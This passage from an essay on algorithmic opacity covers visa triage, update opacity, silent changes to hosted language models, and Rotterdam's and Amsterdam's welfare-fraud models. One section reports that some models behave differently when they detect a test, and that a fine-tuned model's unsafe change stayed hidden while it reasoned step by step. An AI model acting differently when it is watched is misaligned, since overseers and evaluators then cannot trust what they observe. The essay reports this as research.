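Applicants tried to infer the criteria from one another's results. One poster described a friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others asked how large a bank balance to show, or whether a US visa would speed things up. Commenters suggested proving property ownership or getting a letter from an employer.

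People also used one another's experiences to predict waiting times. One poster reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another reasoned that this was an average, so an ordinary application should take half as long. The delays affected job offers and family plans. One woman wanted her parents with her before she gave birth in November and was unsure whether applying again would harm their chances. The official assessment rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms.

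Das and colleagues use the term "epistemic asymmetry" for the gap in knowledge between reviewers, who can interpret the model, and applicants, who can't find out how anyone judges their applications. They also found that applicants thought nationality affected their treatment, and that the assessment did not capture the burden of waiting.

The study is good evidence that a readable model can leave applicants confused, but weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the confusion. Officers made the refusals, so a full account of the decision tree would not have explained to the transit passenger why C$1,500 was too little. Because the posts come from people who chose to write on Reddit, they can't show how common these experiences are. Das and colleagues treat them as individual accounts, not as representative opinion.

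Withholding the system's analysis from officers may keep them from anchoring on it. But an officer then presumably could not tell an applicant why the system had put her in a slower group.

### What might help

There is some evidence that training helps. In the graph experiment, the group with fully correct highlighting predicted better than chance by the seventh practice round, though many of its members never did. The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI, but experience may not have been the cause. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should test directly how people learn when they work with AI. For people to learn from feedback, someone must also find out which decisions were right, for instance by re-examining refusals.

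Explanations can be adapted to their audience in format or in content. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results suggest choosing between weights and rules according to the data. Haag found that the type of explanation alone made no significant difference across studies, so no format seems best everywhere. For content, *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide it. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that information should be connected to something the recipient can do. For example, a visa applicant could use a statement of what counts as sufficient funds far more easily than a description of a decision tree. They propose a conceptual framework but did not test whether it improves understanding.

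Among interactive tools, the warning about unusual flats has the most direct experimental support. The researchers chose those flats themselves, though, and a working system would have to recognise unusual cases on its own. Asking people for their own estimate first also looks promising, because the harm from seeing the formula disappeared in the experiment that did this, but it would take up more of a reviewer's ten minutes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, but did not test this. A tool that let applicants change an input and see the new result would spare them the counterfactual reasoning that people find hard. None of these experiments measured whether such a tool would improve decisions.

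Relying on experts reduces what everyone else has to understand, but experts have limits too, as the pathology study shows. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from comparing institutions. Rost rates accountability as strong for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI and as strained for sentencing tools, but the two fields are so different that his ratings cannot isolate the effect of expert review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that human oversight is a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Experts also need access to the evidence. An immigration lawyer could explain a refusal letter to a Canadian visa applicant, but could not check the triage system for bias because the department has not published the necessary documents.

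## How opacity changes after deployment

An auditor's understanding of a system covers the version she examined and the kinds of case it was handling at the time. Once the system is in use, the mix of applicants changes, developers retrain the model and suppliers alter parts of it. Her knowledge may be out of date within months, even if everyone was open with her.

### When the cases change

Dataset shift occurs when a model performs worse because the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers used to build it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes three causes, with examples from medicine. New record-keeping software may store the same information in a format the model misreads. Wealthier people may move into a poor area and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may reveal that she has a rare condition, leading many more people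 to ask their doctors about it.

Opacity can increase after deployment even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly refuses 5% of eligible employees and 20% of eligible self-employed people. If one in ten eligible applicants is self-employed when the agency tests the tool, the overall rate of wrongful refusals is 6.5%. If that share later rises to four in ten, the rate rises to 11%. An auditor's account of the formula would still be correct, but the published error rate would be much too low. Separate rates for the two groups would have stayed accurate for longer, because only the mix of applicants changed.

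Organisations usually respond to dataset shift by updating the model. Hatherley describes three ways to do this. In conventional updating, developers fix problems when users or occasional audits find them. In dynamic updating, they monitor the system constantly but still release separate updates. In continuous updating, they routinely feed new data back into the model. Frequent updates keep a model closer to current conditions, but they give people less time to learn how each version behaves.

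### Two versions, two answers

Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" to describe what happens when experts who inspect a model cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same case.

In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets different diagnoses. Hatherley calls this change over time at one site diachronic evolution. The doctor might also get a different diagnosis on the same day at a second hospital that uses the same product, which Hatherley calls synchronic variation. It happens when each hospital updates its own copy with its own patients' data, or even with the same data in a different order. By the same process, two regional benefits offices that bought the same tool could end up treating identical claimants differently.

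The doctor cannot assume that the newer diagnosis is better. Hatherley cites research showing that adding training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the group it serves worst.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, that a small update can alter a model's outputs dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The argument about scale is the most convincing. The one about explanation is weaker for guidelines, because a doctor cannot question a document either. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

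### How updates disrupt expectations

People who work with a system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game in which paid participants judged whether 150 objects were defective. They had advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. Accepting its advice earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also get the correct answer without Marvin, but earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice would break even on average, so participants could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever the object was a blue square.

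After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made only mistakes of a kind participants already knew, such as misjudging small blue squares, and these participants did better than before. For another group, the new version got some objects wrong that the old one had got right. These participants did worse than people whose AI had not changed, although their own AI was now more accurate. Their performance recovered as they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

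The payments show how this can happen. Suppose a participant has learned to reject Marvin's advice on the 20 objects in every 100 that it gets wrong. She earns $3.20 on the other 80. The new version gets those 20 right but makes 15 mistakes among the 80 she trusts. If she carries on as before, she earns $2.60 and loses $2.40, leaving her with 20 cents.

Participants saw the result of each choice immediately. A caseworker may wait months to hear that a decision was wrong, if she ever does, so she would probably take longer to adjust. But she knows something about benefit claims, whereas the researchers designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at judging the objects.

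Bansal and colleagues also measured how well ordinary retraining preserves correct answers. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Compatibility score, logistic regression | Compatibility score, neural network |
|---|---|---|
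| Whether an offender will commit another crime | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

All six models became better at ranking people by risk, but the updated logistic regression for hospital deaths gave wrong answers in 60% of the cases the earlier version had got right. Going from 200 cases to 5,000 is a bigger change than most routine updates, so routine updates may be less disruptive than these scores suggest. Still, the scores show that updating a readable model can upset users' expectations as much as updating a neural network can.

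### Remedies for update opacity

Standard explanation methods describe one version of a model at a time, so they cannot show what an update changed. Hatherley considers three remedies that address the change directly.

The first is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two things that actually happened. A refused applicant might ask why the current version turned her down when last month's version accepted someone with the same data. If both versions are short lists of points, a clerk can answer by comparing the lists. For neural networks, the explanation would have to approximate both versions. If each attribution could be off by 0.05, the difference between them could be off by 0.1, which might be larger than the change itself. Hatherley notes that researchers have paid little attention to bi-factual explanations, and warns that these could make users overconfident or add to their workload.

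Dynamic model reporting means telling users after each update what changed, for example with a card that lists new error rates and known weaknesses. Hatherley doubts that developers could do this if they updated a model every other day. He also thinks such cards would be too general to help with a particular case. This second objection seems too pessimistic when developers know where the new errors are. A card with the warning "now unreliable on small blue objects" would have saved Bansal's participants much of their relearning. But developers can write such a card only if they have found the pattern and can describe it in terms the user recognises.

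Update compatibility reduces the disruption without explaining it. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes the new model more heavily for new errors. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a substantial loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested penalties fitted to individual users and found improvements ranging from about 4% for some to 60% for one. Assessing compatibility also requires knowing which answers were right. Hatherley points out that doctors have no agreed test for sepsis, and a benefits agency would have the same difficulty with refusals it never re-examined.

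A high compatibility score can also hide a serious problem. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a model on elderly patients. The model is 95% accurate overall, and it is replaced by a 98% accurate version whose errors are on elderly patients. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly, and that the old version made no errors on them but the new version makes all 20 of its errors there. The new version is right on 930 of the 950 patients the old one got right, so its compatibility score is about 98%, but the error rate for elderly patients has risen from zero to 10%.

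An agency can find such patients by running both versions on the same files. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes between versions. Suppose the old version is wrong about 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the new one about 80. If the update only corrected mistakes, 20 decisions would change. If the two versions shared no errors, 180 would change, with 100 corrections and 80 new mistakes. The error rates are the same in both cases. The measure doesn't show whether a change was an improvement, but staff can review the files whose outcomes changed. It also misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as a refusal that now gives a different reason.

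Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, readable models may often be the best choice when the stakes are high. They would make it much easier to see what an update changed, but someone would still have to compare the versions and tell users about the differences.

### When a system shapes its own records

A system can also influence the data that people later use to check or retrain it. Suppose 2% of claimants in each of two districts commit fraud, but an agency's records show 40 frauds in the first and 10 in the second because it investigated four times as many people in the first. If the agency divides next year's 2,500 investigations in the same proportion as the recorded frauds, it will investigate 2,000 people in the first district and 500 in the second. If investigators choose claimants at random, the agency can expect to find 40 and 10 frauds again.

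| Split of 2,500 investigations | Frauds found in first district | Frauds found in second district |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 500 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,250 and 1,250 | 25 | 25 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 10 | 40 |

When the fraud rates are equal, each district's expected share of the recorded frauds equals its share of the investigations. With the four-to-one split in the first row, the agency would therefore expect to find 40 and 10 frauds again. The new records would seem to confirm the old ones, and a model that had predicted four times as many frauds in the first district would look accurate. The other rows show that any other split would also have seemed right.

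A small real difference in fraud rates would lead to a growing gap in investigations. Suppose the first district's fraud rate were 2.2%, one-tenth higher than the second's, and the agency adjusted the split of investigations every year to match the latest findings. The ratio of investigations would rise by a tenth each year, from 4 to 1 at the start to more than 10 to 1 after ten years.

A record of how many people each district investigated would expose the loop, as long as investigators chose them at random. If a model chose them, the agency would need to set some investigations aside for a random sample. This would leave fewer investigations for the people the model selects, and the sample may take time to produce an answer. Setting aside 250 of the 2,500 investigations would uncover only about five frauds a year, too few to compare the districts reliably.

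Other systems affect their records by preventing the outcomes they predict. In the pneumonia data, intensive care had made patients with asthma look low-risk. A hospital model could create the same error if its warnings led doctors to save patients and developers then retrained it on those patients' records.

### Models that a supplier can change

An organisation that builds on a hosted language model sends text to the supplier's computers and receives text back. The supplier can change the model, the software that runs it or the instructions around it, and can also withdraw the model. The organisation sees only the outputs, so it may not notice that its system has changed or know why.

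Announced upgrades can change a system's output substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays, each out of 1,000 points. The average mark differed between the older and newer model in all five pairs compared, with changes ranging from a fall of 133 points to a rise of 125. Two successive upgrades of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet raised the average by 45 points and then lowered it by 133, so knowing the effect of the first would not have helped anyone predict the effect of the second. A school that made the second upgrade between two school years could have mistaken the lower marks for a decline in its pupils' writing.

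Partway through the study, the provider cut off access to one of the models. An organisation that had used that model to make decisions could not then have rerun a disputed case.

Sunkavalli also found that a user who marked the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, a fall of 19 points, would have required about 100 essays. Agreement with human markers also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected that it might stay the same while marks shifted. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it cannot separate the effect of a new model from that of the software that ran it. Still, it suggests that someone who reruns a fixed set of test cases can easily detect large changes.

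Customers at least know about an upgrade when it has a new name. There is less evidence about changes made under the same name, though several researchers have reported them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they repeated a test two months later through the same connection, ChatGPT's behaviour had completely reversed. However, the connection was labelled as the latest version, so customers should have expected some change.

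Suppliers often let customers request a dated version of a model, which should stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect averaging 1.18 in eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026, and exactly zero in eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and version name were identical and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They could not inspect the model to confirm this, and it is only one case. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, but this is weaker evidence because chance alone could explain it.

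*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned version of a language model changed its answers between June and August. One component of the bias it measured halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single average could have hidden the change. The paper attributes the change to the software that serves the model, which can change even when a customer pins the model version.

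An organisation that monitors a hosted model has to separate real changes from random variation. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version's answers differed from its earlier ones 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. If 5% of an agency's recommendations had changed since last month, the difference might be due to chance. The agency would have to check this regularly, and few agencies that buy a hosted model to save staff time are likely to have planned for that.

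### The gap between tests and use

A model that never changes may still behave differently in use than in testing, because the conditions differ. Researchers usually test chatbots through a programming interface, while most people use a website or an app. When Kirgis and colleagues compared the two, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the programming interface. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An organisation therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that one route always produces more harmful behaviour.

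A model's settings can also hide changes in its behavior. Kaplan studied a small model made less safe by further training on harmful advice. Its answers mostly looked normal when it reasoned step by step before answering, and the change became clear only when this reasoning was turned off. Operators sometimes turn it off to save time and money, so they might learn little about the system they run if they test it with reasoning on. The change was deliberate, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates have such an effect.

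Some recent models also behave differently when they detect a test, which Rost calls adversarial opacity. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Kaplan cites one study in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as usual. But he reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to detect the evaluation.

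If a model may be able to detect tests, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones do. A failed test still reveals a fault, but a model that passes may behave well everywhere or only when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind would not show which.

An agency can get better evidence by re-examining a random sample of real decisions. If 2% were wrong in tests before release and 6% are wrong in use, the test results no longer reflect the system's error rate. But the agency could not conclude that the model had detected that it was being tested, because a change in applicants or an unannounced update could produce the same gap.

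## Two Dutch welfare-fraud models from design to withdrawal

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a model to choose which welfare cases to investigate, and journalists later obtained enough material to follow both from design to withdrawal. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank people who were already on welfare. The model was hard to interpret, and outsiders needed years to obtain it. Amsterdam tried out a tool called Smart Check on new applications in 2023. The city had set out to make the model interpretable and to show people how it worked.

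### Rotterdam's target and records

In 2016, Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture and a local university to help predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were getting more than they were entitled to. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city government's draft report on the project, gives the rule for labelling past cases. A case counted as unlawful if investigators had reclaimed any money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The team decided against predicting deliberate fraud because the records did not always show intent, so a forgotten form and a planned deception got the same label. As written, the rule also did not distinguish adjustments that lowered the benefit from those that raised it.

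The team's first dataset was copied from the records after the investigations. A model trained on it associated living in Suriname or Breda with a much higher likelihood of breaking the rules. Investigators had probably discovered where these people really lived and corrected their addresses, so the model was using the result of an investigation to predict that result. The team then reconstructed what the city had known before each investigation.

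Other gaps were harder to repair. Some of the data on benefits and fraud came from tables whose origin and design nobody had documented, although the welfare department's managers relied on them for their own reports. The team had little time before the pilot, so it used the tables anyway and worked on improving the data supply afterwards.

### A pilot with a control group

In 2017, investigators checked 151 people picked from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 picked at random from all recipients, without knowing who belonged to which group. They ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the random ones. If the model did no better than random selection, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Terminations alone, at 22.5% against 8.9%, were much stronger evidence that the model did better than random selection.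 The project team had asked for at least 300 cases, but the city lacked the staff and time.

The city's report concluded that the model worked, but it also contained two reasons for caution. First, 8% of people with high scores had left welfare for a job or a course, against 3% of the random group, so the model may have been selecting people who were about to leave anyway. Second, the city had previously investigated everyone in the high-scoring group but only 31% of the random group. The team warned that such figures describe the groups and don't explain the scores, but they are what one would expect if the model kept selecting people who had already been investigated.

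The pilot tested an early version of the model, which Rotterdam retrained every year. Only about 70% of the variables were the same in 2020–21 as in 2017–18. In 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in *gekleurde technologie* that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

### The last version Rotterdam used

Accenture's contract ended in 2018, and the city developed the model from then on. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, obtained the version from 2020–21. It used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine yes-or-no questions. Training added the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it. The model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. A tree that included a question about gender could follow it with different questions for men and women,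 so being male might raise one person's score and lower another's.

Some of the inputs would have been unclear even to someone who could follow all 500 trees. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of the WIRED article, reports that half the people in the data had their language coded as "0", and that the city did not know what this code meant. Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' judgements. The model recorded any comment in one field as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used in a risk score.

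The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. About half had the unlawful label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set. Even so, age influenced the score more than any other input. The city had chosen some people at random, some because of tips, and some because it was checking a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. It did not tell the journalists how it had chosen each person, so they could not separate the effect of being young from the effect of how young people were chosen for investigation.

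Lighthouse Reports tested the model by copying the data and changing one characteristic at a time. When everyone in one copy was a woman and everyone in the other a man, the women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. People who had not met the Dutch language requirement were more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had met it two years earlier. These tests are strong evidence of what raised a score, but they don't show whether the higher scores were mistaken. To check that, the journalists needed each person's label, which the city withheld.

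Rotterdam's code included a check for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city never ran it, though officials said they had run similar tests and found disparities. In its own evaluation, the city found the model 50% more accurate than random selection, but an outside expert who saw the results called it "essentially random guessing". If the city's figure refers to successful investigations, and random selection succeeds 21% of the time, the model would have been right about roughly 32 of every 100 people it flagged, and the other 68 would have been investigated needlessly.

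### What recipients could find out, and why Rotterdam stopped

The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Rekenkamer Rotterdam concluded that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm played in their invitation. The auditors also could not trace which ethical choices the city had made, and they blamed the lack of attention to transparency on poorly organised responsibility. Recipients could in theory ask for their data, score and rank, but they would have had no way to interpret them.

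City officials later played down the invitations in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a council member. They described the meeting as a routine conversation, not a fraud investigation, and said staff followed the same procedure however they had selected the person. Lighthouse Reports found that some referrals led to home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Even if the city's account is accurate, a recipient could not have told from the meeting that a model had selected her.

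Accounts of why Rotterdam stopped using its model in 2021 differ. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, after it had changed the selection of variables four times. The Pulitzer Center article attributes the decision to a critical external review. Both may have contributed. The city then worked on a replacement but had paused that work by September 2023.

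The public learned most of this only after Rotterdam stopped using the model. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), a full picture emerged six years after the model was deployed. Rotterdam handed over the model after a year of negotiations but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. The journalists got the data only because officials had accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

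### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, and the model was meant to take over that first reading. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors. Smart Check would predict whether an application was "investigation worthy".

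Amsterdam's own staff built the model with advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an MIT Technology Review article. They chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each input. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's total assets and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

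Amsterdam seems to have consulted more widely than Rotterdam. In 2021 it presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, and responded to criticism by using fewer inputs and dropping age. The committee still objected and in March 2022 told the city to end the experiment. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

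According to Lighthouse Reports, the city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, at no risk to the applicants. The results depended on the measure of fairness used.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
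| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the second row, but by the third it was more often wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors and more weight to those in which they had not. It did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for, grew.

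The pilot in the summer of 2023 covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports states that the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' first reading, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person also reviewed each application. Without that human review, nobody could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications.

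In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm.

### Which forms of opacity Amsterdam removed

Amsterdam removed most of the secrecy. It answered the journalists' request for code and documents at once and gave them several versions of the model. It also reduced prediction opacity, since an expert could see how each of the 15 inputs affected an applicant's score.

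But Smart Check's bias was not visible in the model, even though the model was readable. Nationality was not an input, so there was no nationality curve to inspect, and nobody could change an applicant's nationality and rerun the model, as the journalists did with gender in Rotterdam. Amsterdam had to compare the model's mistakes across groups, which Rotterdam could also have done with its 500 trees. The testing probably did more than the type of model to reveal Smart Check's problems.

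The training labels were no clearer than Rotterdam's. They recorded earlier investigators' judgments, and Amsterdam admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. If 500 out of 1,000 deserve it, the model flags 500 and is right about 350 of them. If only 100 deserve it, the model flags 340 and is right about 70. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch made the threshold too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

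The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, or the reweighting may have affected new cases differently. Some of the change could also be chance, because 1,600 applications would include fairly few wrongly flagged people from each group.

Some obstacles to checking the work remained. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and they had to trust the totals it sent back. The city also could not recreate the original split between training and test data when it repeated parts of its own analysis.

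It is also unclear how much the people affected by Smart Check knew about it. The city put the model in a public register of algorithms in spring 2023, but applicants would have had to know to look there. Neither investigation reports what the city told individual applicants or what investigators learned about why the model had flagged a case.

The process remained opaque after Amsterdam ended the pilot. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Nobody can inspect the caseworkers' judgement as a set of curves, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

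### The two cases, stage by stage

The table sorts facts from both cases by lifecycle stage and by source of opacity. "Not reported" means that the journalists' and officials' accounts do not cover that point, so something may still have gone wrong there.

Two cases cannot show how common these problems are. Both models came from Dutch city governments and concerned welfare, and both cities had withdrawn them by the time the main investigations came out. They are also unusual because outsiders could study them. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its model, and Amsterdam had taken care to build one it was willing to show. Systems that their owners refuse to disclose could be better or worse. The two cases are also weak evidence about private lenders and employers, which have trade secrets to protect and don't answer to an elected council.

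| Stage | Inscrutable evidence | Misaligned priorities | Bounded comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Rotterdam: one label for mistakes and fraud. Amsterdam: "investigation worthy" open to interpretation | Rotterdam: no traceable record of ethical choices. Amsterdam: elected council informed years after work began | Not reported for either city |
| Data | Rotterdam: nobody could explain language code "0". Amsterdam: labels carried over past investigators' judgements | Rotterdam: undocumented tables used because time was short. Amsterdam: not reported | Rotterdam: 44 source tables without a good description. Amsterdam: not reported |
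| Training | Rotterdam: gender could push scores either way. Amsterdam: effect of reweighting on new applicants unclear | Rotterdam: not reported. Amsterdam: city made readability a goal | Rotterdam: 315 inputs and 500 trees. Amsterdam: reduced to 15 inputs |
| Evaluation | Rotterdam: half of training cases unlawful, against 21% in a random sample. Amsterdam: bias changed direction in the pilot | Rotterdam: built-in bias check never run. Amsterdam: no check on parents | Rotterdam: too few staff for the 300 pilot cases requested. Amsterdam: not reported |
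| Procurement | Not reported for either city | Rotterdam: Accenture declined to comment on the lack of transparency. Amsterdam: built in-house | Not reported for either city |
| Use | Rotterdam: positive and negative comments counted the same. Amsterdam: not reported | Rotterdam: manual did not tell caseworkers how the model used their notes. Amsterdam: public register entry, but notice to applicants not reported | Rotterdam: recipients could not interpret their scores. Amsterdam: not reported |
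| Updating | Rotterdam: effect of yearly retraining on who was selected not reported. Amsterdam: smaller gap by nationality, larger gap for parents | Rotterdam: model kept in use through four changes of variables. Amsterdam: not reported | Not reported for either city |
| Withdrawal | Rotterdam: not reported. Amsterdam: cause of the reversed bias unsettled | Rotterdam: labels withheld from journalists. Amsterdam: original data split could not be recreated | Not reported for either city, including whether anyone reviewed past decisions |

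## Whether complete understanding is possible or necessary

Amsterdam's staff could read every curve in Smart Check but did not foresee that its bias would change direction in the pilot. Being able to read a model does not mean understanding it completely. It is less clear what complete understanding would involve, whether anyone could achieve it, and whether an organisation needs it before relying on a system.

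### Three things to know about a program

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, or overall rule, that a program follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

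Suppose a benefits program is meant to accept anyone whose monthly income is below €1,000.

| Form of transparency | What a person knows | A fault that it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The rule the program follows | The limit is €1,000, although the law sets it at €1,100 |
| Structural | How the code applies the rule | The code first rounds income to the nearest €100, so it refuses someone with €960 |
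| Run | What happened on one day, with that day's data | The file had yearly incomes in the monthly column, so the program refused nearly everyone |

Having one of these forms does not guarantee having the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation two popular software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to perform, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Reading the code can also fail to reveal a fault, such as data corrupted by cosmic rays on a telescope carried by a balloon.

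Machine learning involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces. Developers know the training algorithm. They can also trace how a small network's neurons respond to an input, but they may not be able to say what rule the neurons carry out together. In Creel's terms, developers who can't state that rule lack functional transparency for the learned algorithm.

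Complete understanding could therefore mean having all three forms of transparency for every case a system might handle. Creel thinks that removing opacity fully requires all three, but that one may be enough for a particular task. Even all three would not show why a city decided to look for welfare fraud, or whether a mismatch in someone's records is good evidence of fraud.

### What a person could never follow

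Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone who by nature cannot know all its relevant elements. Such opacity is plausible for a person working alone. A network with a million weights needs about a million multiplications to produce one output. At ten seconds each, someone working eight hours a day would need almost a year to check them, and a network with a billion weights would take about 950 years.

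Creel disagrees with Humphreys's suggestion that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough to examine each step. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine the program's logs afterwards, so Creel argues that speed is not the real obstacle. More importantly, someone who had checked every step might still not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed. Following one input through to its output would not explain the whole system either, since other inputs may take more complicated paths.

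The permanence of the limit depends on the tools available. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity is essential only to the extent that a person cannot realistically overcome her limits. Zednik takes a similar view, but allows that some systems may stay opaque even when analyzed with the most powerful methods.

Greif describes a further difficulty that does not depend on a system's size. In older scientific models, people choose each part because it resembles something in the world, as a ball in a model of a molecule stands for an atom. A computer can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so nothing about an addition or a comparison shows what it represents. People have to supply that meaning by interpreting the program's output. This is a good reason not to expect understanding from the basic operations alone, but it does not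 rule out understanding at a higher level, where people already interpret what programs do.

### Programs that no checker can judge

Some limits on understanding programs would apply even to a reader with unlimited patience. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always predict correctly whether it will refuse a given applicant. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, approves the applicant if the checker predicts a refusal, and refuses her otherwise. The checker would be wrong in either case, so no such checker can exist.

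Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The best-known example is the question of whether a program will ever stop, called the halting problem. Creel mentions it as a reason people may be unable to predict some systems' behaviour at all.

But undecidability concerns all possible programs, including ones with unlimited memory and time. A program with a fixed amount of memory may have no room to run the checker, so the trick above would fail. Most scoring systems are also certain to stop, because they perform a fixed number of calculations. A benefits tool with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of inputs. At 1,000 cases a second, an auditor could run the tool on all of them in under 18 minutes.

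Undecidability also does not prevent people from proving things about a particular program, so it is a poor argument for calling a credit score unknowable, although it is a good reason not to promise a universal auditing tool. It matters more when a system can write and run its own programs, as some language models can, although these systems run on finite computers too.

### Questions that take too long to answer

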